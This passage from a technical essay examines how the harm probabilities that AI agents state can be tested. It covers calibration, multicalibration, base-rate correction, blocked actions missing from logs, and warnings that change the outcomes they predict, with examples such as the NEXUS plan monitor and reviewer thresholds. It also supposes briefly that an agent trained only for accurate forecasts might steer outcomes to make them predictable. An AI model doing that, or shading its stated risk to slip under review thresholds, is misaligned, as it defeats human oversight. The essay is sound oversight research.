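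In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) considers whether a case might have a "deep" risk that takes account of everything there is to know about it. He points out that every added detail shrinks the set of matching cases until only the case itself is left. Even a coin toss might become perfectly predictable to someone who knew the position and momentum of every molecule in the thumb, the coin and the table. Dawid thinks nobody who asks about the chance of heads has such detailed information in mind. He also sees little evidence that frequencies settle to a stable value before that level of detail is reached.

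Repeating a state gives frequencies between 0 and 1 when something in it is random, often the agent itself. For example, Suvarna and colleagues recorded 26 successes in 32 attempts for GLM-5.2 on one task. Such a frequency shows how much of the risk comes from variation in the agent's own later steps. It can't show how likely it is that somebody needs the files, because whether somebody needs them is the same in every repetition.

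### Every state that fits what the agent had seen

An agent can't be expected to know that a colleague in another office needs a file if nothing it has read mentions this. So a fairer frequency might come from all the states that would have looked the same to the agent, with its history $h_t$ and its proposed action $a_t$ held fixed:

$$P(Y=1\mid h_t,a_t).$$

For the directory without a backup, this is 10%. Dawid similarly argues that a test of a weather forecaster should be able to pick out any group of days, such as the Tuesdays after two days of rain, using only the information the forecaster had. If she uses that information well, her average forecast should match the frequency of rain in each such group. Dawid also shows that if two forecasters have the same information and both pass every test of this kind, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This result gets something close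 to an individual risk from group frequencies, but it holds only in the limit, so it does not determine the right number for any single day. Also, no forecasting method is guaranteed to pass these tests.

An agent's history hardly ever repeats, which makes it hard to find matching cases from which to take a frequency. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, note that a forecast is easy to interpret as a frequency when the forecaster sees only a few facts, because many cases then share those facts. This breaks down when each case has a unique record, and the history of an agent that has read twenty files is almost certainly unique. A tester could create matching states artificially, for example by building 1,000 file servers that all look the same to the agent. But the tester would then decide how many of them contain a file that somebody needs, and so would set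 the frequency.

An agent can also meet this target without investigating. If it never checks for backups, it can't tell the 100 risky directories from the other 900, so the right answer for it is 1%. It would be calibrated given what it knew, even though it could have learned more by running a single command.

### The same type of task

The frequency of harm among "deletions of old directories" is easy to understand, and a company may already have the data for it. Insurers price policies in a similar way. But if 1% of these deletions cause harm, an agent that looks for a backup, finds none and says 10% would seem to overstate the risk tenfold. Judging the agent against this frequency penalizes it for using what it learned about the particular deletion.

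It is also unclear which actions count as the same type. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the share of his other exams that he failed, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Each is a reasonable estimate if nothing else is known, but they usually differ because the first reflects Karl's ability and the second reflects the difficulty of the exam. The same problem arises when an agent has caused losses in 3% of all its tasks and other agents have caused losses in 1% of deletions. Combining the two frequencies sensibly requires a model of both the agent and the task, and Dawid says it is far from obvious how to do this.

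Karl could also retake the exam many times, just as a tester can run one agent repeatedly on one task. Dawid shows that if nothing changes between attempts, data on other students and other exams add nothing to the long-run result. But each failure might lower Karl's confidence and make the next failure more likely. Dawid compares this to drawing balls from an urn that starts with one red ball and one green one, where each drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of red on the first draw is one half, but the long-run share of red is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. An agent that keeps notes from one run to the next could behave similarly, so the harm frequency over its next 1,000 deletions need not equal the probability that the first one causes harm.

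### Every action given the same number

Calibration groups actions by the probability of harm the agent states, so deletions, emails and payments count together if the agent gives them the same probability. The tester doesn't have to decide what makes actions similar, and the result matters directly to anyone who applies a threshold to the stated probability. But actions in the same group can have very different risks.

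Take the agent that never checks for backups and says 1% every time. Of the 1,000 actions that it gives 1%, 10 end in loss, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it is wrong about every single group. The risk is 0% for the 900 directories with a backup and 10% for the 100 without. Its expected Brier score is

$$0.01\times0.99=0.0099,$$

and that of an agent that checks, and says 0% or 10%, is

$$0.9\times0+0.1\times(0.1\times0.9)=0.0090.$$

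The difference of 0.0009 is the average squared distance between 1% and the true risk in each group, $0.9\times0.01^2+0.1\times0.09^2$. The logarithmic score separates the two agents better, with scores of 0.056 and 0.033.

Under the company's thresholds, a person reviews any action with a stated probability of harm from 1% to 20%. The agent that checks therefore sends 100 deletions to a reviewer, including all 10 that would cause a loss, while the other agent sends all 1,000. If the other agent said 0.9% instead of 1%, it would still be almost perfectly calibrated, but nobody would review any of its deletions.

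According to Dawid, forecasts based on more information vary around forecasts based on less, so where the less informed forecaster says 40%, the better informed one says 40% on average. In the same way, the 0% and 10% forecasts here average 1%. Both agents can therefore be right given what they knew, and a calibration test that groups actions only by the stated number can't show which agent knew more.

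### Calibration within subgroups

One remedy is to check calibration separately in many groups of actions. Computer scientists call this multicalibration. Given a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, the test requires, for every group $S$ in $\mathcal{C}$ and every stated value $v$,

$$P(Y=1\mid i\in S,\ p_i=v)\approx v.$$

The agent that always says 1% fails if $\mathcal{C}$ includes "directories without a backup", because 10% of the actions in that group end in loss, but it may pass if nobody thought of backups when choosing the groups. Dividing the actions into more groups also leaves fewer harms to count in each, and this example has only 10 in total.

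*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), a philosophical paper about risk scores for people, disputes the common view that a score calibrated within each group means the same thing for every person, whatever group she belongs to. It argues that each person could also be classified in many other ways, and that each classification may suggest a different probability for her. Saying that the score means the same "on average" avoids treating a group rate as an individual's probability, but it does not answer this objection. Similarly, an agent's 10% estimates could match the harm frequency for deletions as a whole and for emails as a whole, while the deletions of shared directories among them end in harm 30% of the time.

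Roth and Tolbert accept that no statistical method can settle the probability of a single case, but argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two models fit the evidence equally well but differ substantially on a large share of cases. A tester can check those cases as a group, and at least one of the models must be wrong there. For the two agents above, the directories without a backup are such a group, because one agent expects 1 loss among the 100 and the other expects 10. This suggests that a tester could choose groups for a harm test with little effort by getting stated probabilities from two agents, or from one agent with and without an extra check, and labeling outcomes where the answers are furthest apart. This works less well when there are few disputed actions, which is likely for the most serious harms.

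### Outcome indistinguishability

Dwork and colleagues approach the question from a different direction. They treat a predictor as a way of generating outcomes. For each case $i$ with stated probability $p_i$, one flips a coin that lands on "harm" with that probability and writes down the result. The predictor is good if nobody can tell these invented outcomes from the real ones. Formally, a distinguisher $A$ is a procedure that reads a case and an outcome and answers 0 or 1, and a predictor is outcome indistinguishable with respect to a class $\mathcal{A}$ of distinguishers and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ if, for every $A$ in $\mathcal{A}$,

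$$\bigl|\Pr[A(i,\text{real outcome})=1]-\Pr[A(i,\text{generated outcome})=1]\bigr|\le\varepsilon .$$

The definition doesn't require individual probabilities to exist. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a world in which half of all cases are certain to have the outcome and the other half are certain not to, but no efficient procedure can tell which are which. Saying 50% for every case is then the best anyone can do with limited computing power, although the true chance in each is 0% or 100%. Similarly, an agent that says 10% for each directory without a backup is doing the best it can if nothing it could check would show which ten the owners need.

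The strictness of the test depends heavily on what the distinguishers can see. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival. The board may see only patients and outcomes, or it may also see the program's prediction for each of those patients, query the program about patients of its own choosing, or read the program's code. Indistinguishability to a board that sees predictions for sampled patients is roughly equivalent to multicalibration. Passing is harder when the board can query the program or read its code, and under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, predictors that pass these stricter tests must sometimes be far larger than the tests themselves. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors need to be able to query a risk-prediction program, not merely read its past predictions. For an agent, that would mean asking for its stated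 harm probability on altered versions of an action, such as the same deletion with a backup added, which recorded runs alone do not allow.

The tolerance is an absolute difference, so a useful one has to be well below the base rate of the harm. For example, suppose a test outputs 1 when there was no backup and a loss followed, or when there was a backup and no loss followed. On real outcomes it outputs 1 with probability $0.01+0.90=0.91$. On outcomes generated by the agent that always says 1%, the probability is $0.001+0.891=0.892$. The gap is 0.018, and no other test based on backups and losses gives a larger one. With a tolerance of 0.02, this agent therefore passes even though it ignores backups.

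### What an agent learns when it learns to predict failure

Hathidara's October 2026 study shows how much a result depends on which actions a tester compares. Its target is the probability of success given what the agent had seen so far, $P(Y=1\mid h_t)$. In practice no two histories match, and each step is labeled with whether its own run succeeded.

Hathidara measured AUROC on recorded runs. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly drawn step from a successful run has a higher stated confidence than a randomly drawn step from a failed run. The table also gives the AUROC of the predictor mentioned earlier, which used only the step number and the length of the output.

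| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length alone | Trained confidence with those two factors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Step number and output length do so well mainly because successful and failed runs differ in length. In the live household game, 20.1% of the untrained agent's runs succeeded, but only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs, so failed runs were about four times as long on average. A step late in a run therefore almost certainly belongs to a failure. The trained confidence still contains information beyond this difference in length, as the last column shows.

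Hathidara ran the live agent several times on each of 128 held-out household tasks and computed AUROC in four ways that differ only in which steps he compared. The first three rows use only the first three steps of each run, where the step number alone does no better than guessing. The last row uses all steps. The last column covers four versions of the training reward.

| Comparison | What it compares | Before training | After training |
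|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 |
| Between tasks | The same, with each step's confidence replaced by the average for its task | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Within a task | Steps of successful and failed runs at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 |
| Within a task at equal depth | The same, at the same step number | 0.633 | 0.607 to 0.685 |

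Training raised the pooled figure for all four rewards. The within-task figures did not detectably change, and no version met the success criterion Hathidara had set for them in advance. The agent had become better at recognizing, from the first step, which tasks it would fail, but no better at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. The within-task estimates are uncertain because only 15 to 20 tasks had both successful and failed runs. In TextWorld the agent improved within tasks, but only early in the run, and Hathidara could not establish whether the calibration reward was responsible.

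The large calibration gain also looks smaller once we account for the base rate. The agent's mean confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8.2% and 16.3%, much closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful runs, and Hathidara says that much of the improvement is the agent learning this base rate. The Brier score over all steps fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but an agent that answered 5.7% every time would score about 0.054.

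None of this measured harm, but a harm score could go wrong in the same ways. Long runs contain more actions and so more chances to do damage, and runs that do damage may end early because somebody steps in. Either pattern would make a score that only counted steps appear to predict harm. A tester can check for this by computing the AUROC of the step number alone. A harm score could also do well by rating tasks that involve deletion as riskier than tasks that only read files, without distinguishing dangerous deletions from safe ones. That is enough for a company deciding which tasks a person should supervise. If the score is used to decide whether a particular deletion should go ahead, the within-task comparisons matter, and they require several runs of the same task with different outcomes. Few tasks will have such runs when the harm is rare.

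The base rate also depends on whether the tester counts runs or steps. With success labels, the same agent had a base rate of 20.1% by one count and 5.7% by the other. The frequencies of harm per action and per run can differ as much, so an agent could be well calibrated for one and badly miscalibrated for the other.

### When a test set has more harm in it than real use

Test sets for harm usually contain far more of it than ordinary work does, because testers who want to see harmful actions have to include them. Suppose half the actions in a test set are harmful and the agent is perfectly calibrated on it, so that when it says 90%, harm follows 90% of the time. If one action in 1,000 is harmful in real use, a stated 90% there corresponds to a harm frequency of about 0.9%.

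Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, and the agent states a 90% probability of harm for 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones. In the test, 90% of those 100 actions are harmful, as the agent stated. If only 1,000 of every million actions in real use are harmful, and the agent treats each kind as it did in the test, it states 90% for 90 harmful actions and 9,990 harmless ones. Of those 10,080 actions, 0.89% end in harm.

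The general rule is simplest in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. With $\pi_{\text{test}}$ and $\pi_{\text{use}}$ as the two base rates,

$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}}=\frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-p_{\text{test}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})} .$$

For the 90% this is $9\times(1/999)/1=0.0090$.

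| Calibrated probability on a half-harmful test set | Probability in use with 1 harm per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9.0% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

The correction follows from Bayes' rule and assumes that harmful actions get the same spread of stated probabilities in use as in the test, and that harmless actions do too. Only the proportions of the two kinds may change. Statisticians call this label shift. If the assumption holds, AUROC is the same in the test and in use, because it does not depend on those proportions. Calibration does depend on them, so it carries over only with the correction. The tester also needs to know the base rate of harm in use. When the corrected probability is small, it is almost proportional to that rate. At one harm per 10,000 actions, the 90% corresponds to 0.09%.

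An agent that expects ordinary work could therefore do badly on such a test even if its estimates are accurate in ordinary use. If it gives a 0.9% probability of harm to actions that cause harm 90% of the time in the test set, it greatly understates the risk there, but 0.9% may be exactly right in use. A tester can tell the agent the base rate before asking, or weight the outcomes so that harmful and harmless actions have the same proportions as in real use. For the half-harmful set, each harmful action would get a weight of 0.002 and each harmless one 1.998.

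Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, present a monitoring program whose risk score is calibrated to a mix of cases that its designers chose. The program reads an agent's plan before any tool runs and allows it, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or returns it for revision. It relies mainly on nine fixed rules and a check for things like passwords and sensitive file paths. The risk score comes from a logistic regression on nine features of the plan, including its length, its cost and whether any step is irreversible. Hossain and colleagues trained the regression on a synthetic benchmark of 428 plans that they generated from nine templates. They then calibrated the score with Platt scaling, which reduced the ECE on the 128 test plans from 0.085 to 0.013. They write that the thresholds on the score therefore operate on a scale that "meaningfully reflects empirical unsafe rates".

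The score reflects the rates in the benchmark, where the designers labeled 103 of the 128 test plans, or 80%, unsafe. The program blocks a plan that breaks exactly one critical rule if the score is at least 75%. But 75% is below the benchmark's average, so a plan with that score is less likely to be unsafe than a plan drawn at random from the test set. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe in actual use, the odds correction would turn 75% into about 0.07%. The threshold may still be sensible, since a broken critical rule is strong evidence by itself, but it can't be read as a 75% chance of harm. The overall calibration result also doesn't show that the score is calibrated for plans that break exactly one critical rule, where the score matters most.

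Hossain and colleagues call their synthetic results "upper bounds rather than deployment estimates". Their other tests show how the assumption behind the odds correction can fail. On the synthetic test plans, the program flagged 97 of 103 unsafe plans and 1 of 25 safe ones, so a flag was about 24 times as likely for an unsafe plan. On the existing AgentHarm benchmark, which has 176 harmful and 176 harmless behaviours, it flagged about 70% of the harmful ones and 68% of the harmless ones. Many of the behaviours come in pairs that use the same tools and differ only in what the user wants, which a program given only the plan cannot detect. If one plan in 1,000 were harmful, a flagged plan would have a 2.3% chance of being harmful if real plans resembled the synthetic ones, and 0.1%, the same as without the flag, if they resembled AgentHarm.

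## Actions that were blocked or never taken

The riskiest actions often never run, as the 20% cut-off in the first example showed, so their outcomes are missing from the record. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. In bail decisions, for example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases him, and judges don't release defendants at random (Lakkaraju et al., 2017, *The Selective Labels Problem*). The problem is still central to evaluating AI systems in areas where people make the decisions. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the evaluators hope to improve.

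### A review of 1,000 actions

Suppose an agent gives each of 1,000 actions a 20% probability of harm, and 200 of them would end in harm if all ran. The agent is right on average. Of these actions, 400 are visibly risky, and 160 of those would end in harm, compared with 40 of the other 600. Reviewers allow a random tenth of the risky actions and all of the others.

| Group | Proposed | Would end in harm | Ran | Ended in harm | Weight of each action that ran | Weighted harms |
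|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibly risky | 400 | 160 | 40 | 16 | 10 | 160 |
| Other | 600 | 40 | 600 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 640 | 56 | | 200 |

The log contains 56 harms among the 640 actions that ran, or 8.75%, so the agent's stated probabilities look more than twice too high. The usual 95% interval around 8.75% runs from 6.6% to 10.9%, so the tester would be confident in the wrong number, and a larger sample would not fix this. If the tester counted the 360 blocked actions as harmless because they harmed nobody, the rate would be 5.6%.

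The last two columns of the table correct this. Each risky action that ran had a one in ten chance of running, so it stands for ten proposed actions and gets a weight of 10. The other actions that ran get a weight of 1. The weighted total is 200 harms in 1,000 actions. Manapat explains such weights with a coin example in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe. If someone flipped a fair coin an unknown number of times and got ten heads, the best guess is that they flipped it 20 times.

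The bias arises because the reviewers use information that the agent's number does not reflect. A better agent that gave 40% to the risky actions and 6.7% to the others would look calibrated even without weights, because the observed frequencies, 16 of 40 and 40 of 600, match its numbers. If reviewers go only by the stated probability, the frequency for each number stays correct as long as some actions with that number run. The 20% cut-off discussed earlier hid the most dangerous actions completely but did not distort the frequencies for the rest.

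Measured discrimination is lower in the log even for the better agent. Its AUROC is 0.75 over all 1,000 actions but 0.62 over the 640 in the log, because the log omits most of the risky actions that the agent ranked correctly.

Recalibrating on this log would replace the first agent's 20% with 8.75%. This would improve the Brier score on the log from 0.093 to 0.080 but worsen it on all 1,000 actions from 0.160 to 0.173.

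### The counterfactual calibration curve

Let $R=1$ if an action ran and $R=0$ if it did not. Let $Y^{\mathrm{run}}$ be the outcome label that the action would have if it ran, whether or not it did. For actions that ran, $Y^{\mathrm{run}}$ is the label $Y$ in the log. For the others it is missing. (The counterfactual definition of harm has a different gap, because it compares an action that did run with a default that did not.) The counterfactual calibration curve gives, for each stated probability $p$, how often harm would follow if every action with that number ran:

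$$c(p)=P(Y^{\mathrm{run}}=1\mid p).$$

The agent is calibrated in this sense if $c(p)=p$. The name and the formulas below come from medicine. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, wanted to predict a person's risk of heart disease without statins, from records in which some people started taking statins during the study. They show that a tester can compute the curve from logged data in two ways. With $X$ for everything the log contains about an action, the regression formula is

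$$c(p)=\mathrm{E}\bigl[\,P(Y=1\mid X,\,R=1,\,p)\;\big|\;p\,\bigr].$$

The tester estimates the frequency of harm among the actions of each kind that ran, then averages these frequencies over all proposed actions. In the example, that is $0.4\times40\%+0.6\times6.67\%=20\%$. The inverse weighting formula is

$$c(p)=\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{R}{P(R=1\mid X,\,p)}\;Y\;\Big|\;p\right],$$

which is the weighted count from the table, $(10\times16+1\times40)/1{,}000$.

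The frequency of harm at a stated probability is the average of the frequencies for each kind of action $X$. If the actions of one kind that ran are a fair sample of that kind, the others would have caused harm equally often had they run, so we can use only the actions with $R=1$. For those actions, $Y^{\mathrm{run}}$ is $Y$, which gives the regression formula. The weighting formula follows because dividing by the chance of running makes up exactly for the actions that did not run.

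Neither formula requires the agent to be a good forecaster or to have seen everything in $X$. For example, if reviewers decide based on a directory's owner, the tester has to know the owner, but the agent doesn't need to have read that field. If the agent states many different probabilities, the tester still has to group them into bins or smooth the curve. Boyer and colleagues derive similar formulas for AUROC, in which each pair of actions is weighted by the product of the two actions' weights. This restores the better agent's AUROC of 0.75.

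Boyer and colleagues suggest the weighting formula when the harm is very rare or the tester knows how the decisions to let actions through were made, and the regression formula when the tester understands well what leads to the outcome. Harm is usually rare in these tests, which favours weighting.

### Combining the two estimates

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, combine the two formulas in a doubly robust estimator. Write $\hat e(X)$ for the estimated chance that an action runs and $\hat m(X)$ for the estimated frequency of harm if it does. For the $n_b$ actions in bin $b$,

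$$\hat c_b=\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i\in b}\left[\hat m(X_i)+\frac{R_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\hat m(X_i)\bigr)\right].$$

The estimator starts with the predicted harm for every action, including the blocked ones, and then uses the actions that ran to correct the prediction. The result is right in large samples if either the predicted harm or the estimated chance of running is right. The table shows the results in the 1,000-action example when the tester gets one or both wrong for the risky actions, which have a true 10% chance of running and a true harm frequency of 40%.

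| Tester's estimates for the risky actions | Regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs 10%, harm 40% (both right) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Runs 10%, harm 10% | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| Runs 20%, harm 40% | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| Runs 20%, harm 10% (both wrong) | 8% | 12% | 14% |

Coston and colleagues also give a confidence interval, based on how much the terms in square brackets vary within a bin. If both estimates are right, the interval in the example is 20% plus or minus 6.3 percentage points. If all 1,000 actions had run, it would be plus or minus 2.5 points, and matching that precision with the reviewed log would take about 6.4 times as many proposed actions.

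Coston and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 artificial cases, where they knew every outcome, and on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide whether to investigate a family, and an investigation can lower the risk. The researchers compared a model trained on what happened after all calls with a model trained to predict the risk if nobody investigates. On the artificial data, the first model scored better against the recorded outcomes, although the second was the better model. The doubly robust estimates came closest to the true values.

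The hotline data gave the same pattern. Scoring against recorded outcomes favoured the first model, scoring only on calls that nobody investigated showed a tie, and the doubly robust estimate favoured the second. Nobody knows the true counterfactual outcomes for those calls, so Coston and colleagues looked for other evidence, including how well each model's score predicted whether social workers would later place a child outside the home. The first model had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the second had 0.62. This supports their conclusion, provided that social workers are good judges of risk.

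### Three assumptions, applied to agents

The formulas need three assumptions, which statisticians call consistency, exchangeability and positivity. Agents can violate all of them.

Consistency means that if an action ran, its logged outcome is the outcome that action has when it runs. Boyer and colleagues list hidden versions of a treatment as one way this can fail. For example, a reviewer might make a backup before approving a deletion, and the log would then show a harmless deletion even though the agent had proposed deleting without a backup. A cruder error is to assign one action's outcome to another. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, a monitoring model can block an action, after which the agent proposes a revised one from the same state. If the run then ends well, a tester who labeled every proposal with the outcome of its run would record the blocked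 action as harmless, although the outcome belongs to the revised action.

Exchangeability means that, among actions that look the same in the log, the ones that ran were as dangerous as the ones that did not. It fails if reviewers use information that is missing from the log. Suppose reviewers remember which directories people still use, so the 40 risky actions they let through cause 4 harms instead of 16. Weighting then gives $4\times10+40=80$ harms, or 8%, although the true figure is still 20%, and no one could detect the error from the log.

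*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden information leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that when the decision-maker sees more than the log contains, the data determine only a range for some measures of performance. A tester can always compute a crude range by assuming first that none of the blocked actions would have caused harm, then that all of them would have. In the original example, with 360 blocked actions, the range is 5.6% to 41.6%. The agent's 20% falls within it, but so does almost any other plausible number. If the tester assumes that the blocked risky actions were at least as dangerous as the risky ones that ran, the range narrows to between 20% and 41.6%, so the agent's 20% cannot be too high.

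Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had reviewers label 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases, and found only moderate agreement about which were risky (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). This disagreement makes reviewers' opinions less reliable as ground truth, but it can help with missing outcomes. If a company assigns actions to reviewers at random, the lenient reviewers will allow some actions that the strict ones would have blocked, and the company can see what happens. Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges to compare a predictive model with human decisions, even when the judges know things that the data leave out.

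Turan also models reviewers who get tired as more actions reach them. If real reviewers do too, an action's chance of running depends on how busy the reviewer was, which a log of actions may omit. The omission does not bias the estimate if busy hours have the same mix of actions as quiet ones, but it does if an agent proposes its most dangerous actions in bursts.

The assumption is easier to defend when the agent itself decides not to act. A language model's choice depends on the text in its context and on random sampling. If the log contains all of that text, whether the agent went ahead can't depend on anything else about the environment, such as a colleague's unmentioned need for a file. A tester could run the model many times from the same context and use the fraction of runs in which it takes the action as the chance that the agent acts. If the agent never takes the action, however,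 there are no outcomes of that action to weight.

Always blocking some kinds of action violates positivity, the assumption that every kind of action has some chance of running. Suppose a rule always blocks 100 of the 400 risky actions, and 90 of those would have ended in harm. Reviewers let through 30 of the remaining 300, and 7 cause harm. Each of the 30 stands for 10 actions, so weighting gives 70 harms among the 300. With the 40 harms among the other 600 actions, the total is $70+40=110$ harms in 900 actions, or 12.2%. This estimate is correct for the 900, but the log has no outcomes for the 100 most dangerous actions. Regression would still produce a number for them, but only by assuming that they resemble actions that ran.

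*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls positivity "rarely reasonable" under selective labels, because the cases that people find easiest to rule out never get an outcome. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving such cases out, since nobody needs a risk score for a decision that is already certain. Leaving them out makes sense if a company will keep its rule, but it is less helpful if the company wants to know whether it could safely replace the rule with the agent's own estimate, because it would then rely on the estimate in cases where nobody has tested it.

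The estimate is also unreliable when risky actions have a very small chance of being allowed to run. If reviewers let through only 1% of them, 4 would run, each with a weight of 100. One harm among those 4 would give an estimate of 14%, and two would give 24%.

The weights also multiply over a run. Suppose the agent states the probability that harm will occur before the run ends if nobody intervenes. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, address the same problem in medicine, where patients may start or stop a treatment at any visit. They stop counting a patient's data once the patient departs from the treatment plan being evaluated, and weight the remaining data by the inverse of the chance of having followed the plan so far. They warn that scoring a model only on patients who happened to follow the plan is prone to selection bias, and the same applies to scoring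 an agent only on uninterrupted runs. If each step has a 90% chance of passing review, 35% of ten-step runs go uninterrupted, and each gets a weight of about 3. Only 0.5% of fifty-step runs go uninterrupted, each with a weight of about 194, so a tester would need a huge number of runs.

### Warnings that prevent the harm

In the cases so far, the stated probability had no effect on what happened. But when it determines whether a person reviews an action, the review can prevent the harm, as in the earlier trash folder example. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they predict. Their example is a bank that charges a customer a high interest rate because it expects a default. The high rate then makes default more likely. Harm warnings usually have the opposite effect, making the predicted harm less likely.

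Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions, 30 of which would cause harm if nobody checked them. A company has a person check every deletion with a stated probability of harm of at least 5%, and a check prevents nine in ten harms. The agent correctly says 30% for each deletion, so the person checks them all, and 3 end in harm. The agent's estimate now looks ten times too high. If the company retrains the agent on these outcomes, it will say 3%. Nobody will then check the next 100 deletions, and 30 will end in harm. Retraining on those outcomes will bring the estimate back to 30%, and the cycle will repeat.

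Perdomo and colleagues call this kind of retraining repeated risk minimization. They show that it converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes in the model cause only small changes in the outcomes. It converges to a performatively stable model, which is the best predictor of the outcomes that its own predictions bring about. Without these conditions, it may never converge. A threshold violates the condition on outcomes, because moving the stated probability from 4.9% to 5% changes the frequency of harm from 30% to 3%.

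If the company responds more gradually, the agent can become calibrated without anyone benefiting. Suppose the company checks a share of the deletions equal to three times the stated probability $p$, up to 100%, and a check always prevents the harm. The frequency of harm is then $0.3\,(1-3p)$. Retraining moves the agent from 30% to 3%, then 27%, then 5%, and eventually to 15.8%, where it is perfectly calibrated and about 16 of every 100 deletions end in harm. If it had said 34% each time, the company would have checked every deletion and prevented all the harm, but the agent's calibration error would have been 34 points.

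The forecast with the lowest loss doesn't have to be calibrated either. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias moves slightly towards the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the coin would land heads 70% of the time if forecasts had no effect. The stable forecast is 72.2%, which matches how often heads then comes up. But a forecast of 75% has the lowest expected squared error, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Heads then comes up only 72.5% of the time. An agent that both forecasts harm and chooses actions could have a similar incentive to make outcomes more predictable if its training rewarded only accurate forecasts.

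van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, reach a striking conclusion about medical risk scores. If a score is well calibrated both before doctors start using it and afterwards, it was useless for their decisions, because the frequency of the outcome did not change for any group. Their proof covers a simple setting in which the score adds one yes-or-no fact about the patient to a policy that had treated everybody the same way. But the logic applies to harm warnings too. If people act on a warning and their response works, the frequency of harm among those actions has to fall.

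Discrimination can mislead in the same way. The better agent from before gave 40% to the 400 risky actions and 6.7% to the rest. If reviewers check all of the risky actions and prevent nine in ten of the harms those actions would have caused, the total falls from 200 harms to 56, and the agent's AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.44, worse than random guessing. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, when high-risk patients start receiving a treatment that nobody received before, a lower AUROC after deployment is a sign that the score helped, and a higher one is a sign that it did harm.

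Much of the later research on performative prediction looks for better ways to reach stable points. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) surveys many variants of repeated retraining, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms, those whose average regret shrinks to zero, converge to stability. But a company deciding whether to check an action needs to know how likely harm is if nobody checks it, so a stable forecast is the wrong goal for harm probabilities.

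### Ways to get the missing outcomes

One remedy is to let some actions through at random, as Stripe did with card payments. Its program gave each payment a fraud score and blocked those above 50. A model trained a year later on the remaining payments looked much worse in validation. Manapat attributes the drop mainly to the blocked payments missing from the data, rather than to fraudsters adapting.

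Manapat illustrates the solution with invented figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, and the company lets a random 5% of those through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 are fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among all 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, so the program catches about 80,000 of 90,000, or 89%. An improved version lets through many payments just above the threshold, where the outcome is most uncertain, and almost none with a score near 100. The company records each payment's chance of being let through to calculate the weights later.

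Random release makes exchangeability and positivity true by design for the actions it covers, because a random number determines which ones are released and the tester knows the odds. The drawback is the harm that the released actions do. The table shows this for the 400 risky actions in the example, using the doubly robust estimate with both inputs correct.

| Share of risky actions released at random | Harms from those actions | 95% margin around the 20% estimate |
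|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | ±8.7 points |
| 10% | 16 | ±6.3 points |
| 50% | 80 | ±3.1 points |
| 100% | 160 | ±2.5 points |

Manapat imagines a company setting aside $10,000 a month for deliberate fraud losses. This is acceptable when the company can repay the losses, but not when an agent might leak medical records or wipe someone's only copy of a thesis. Even when the harms are small, the people who bear them are often not the ones who agreed to the experiment. Randomly releasing blocked actions therefore suits low-stakes, reversible actions, and good calibration on those, such as changes to scratch files, may not carry over to riskier ones, such as changes to payroll.

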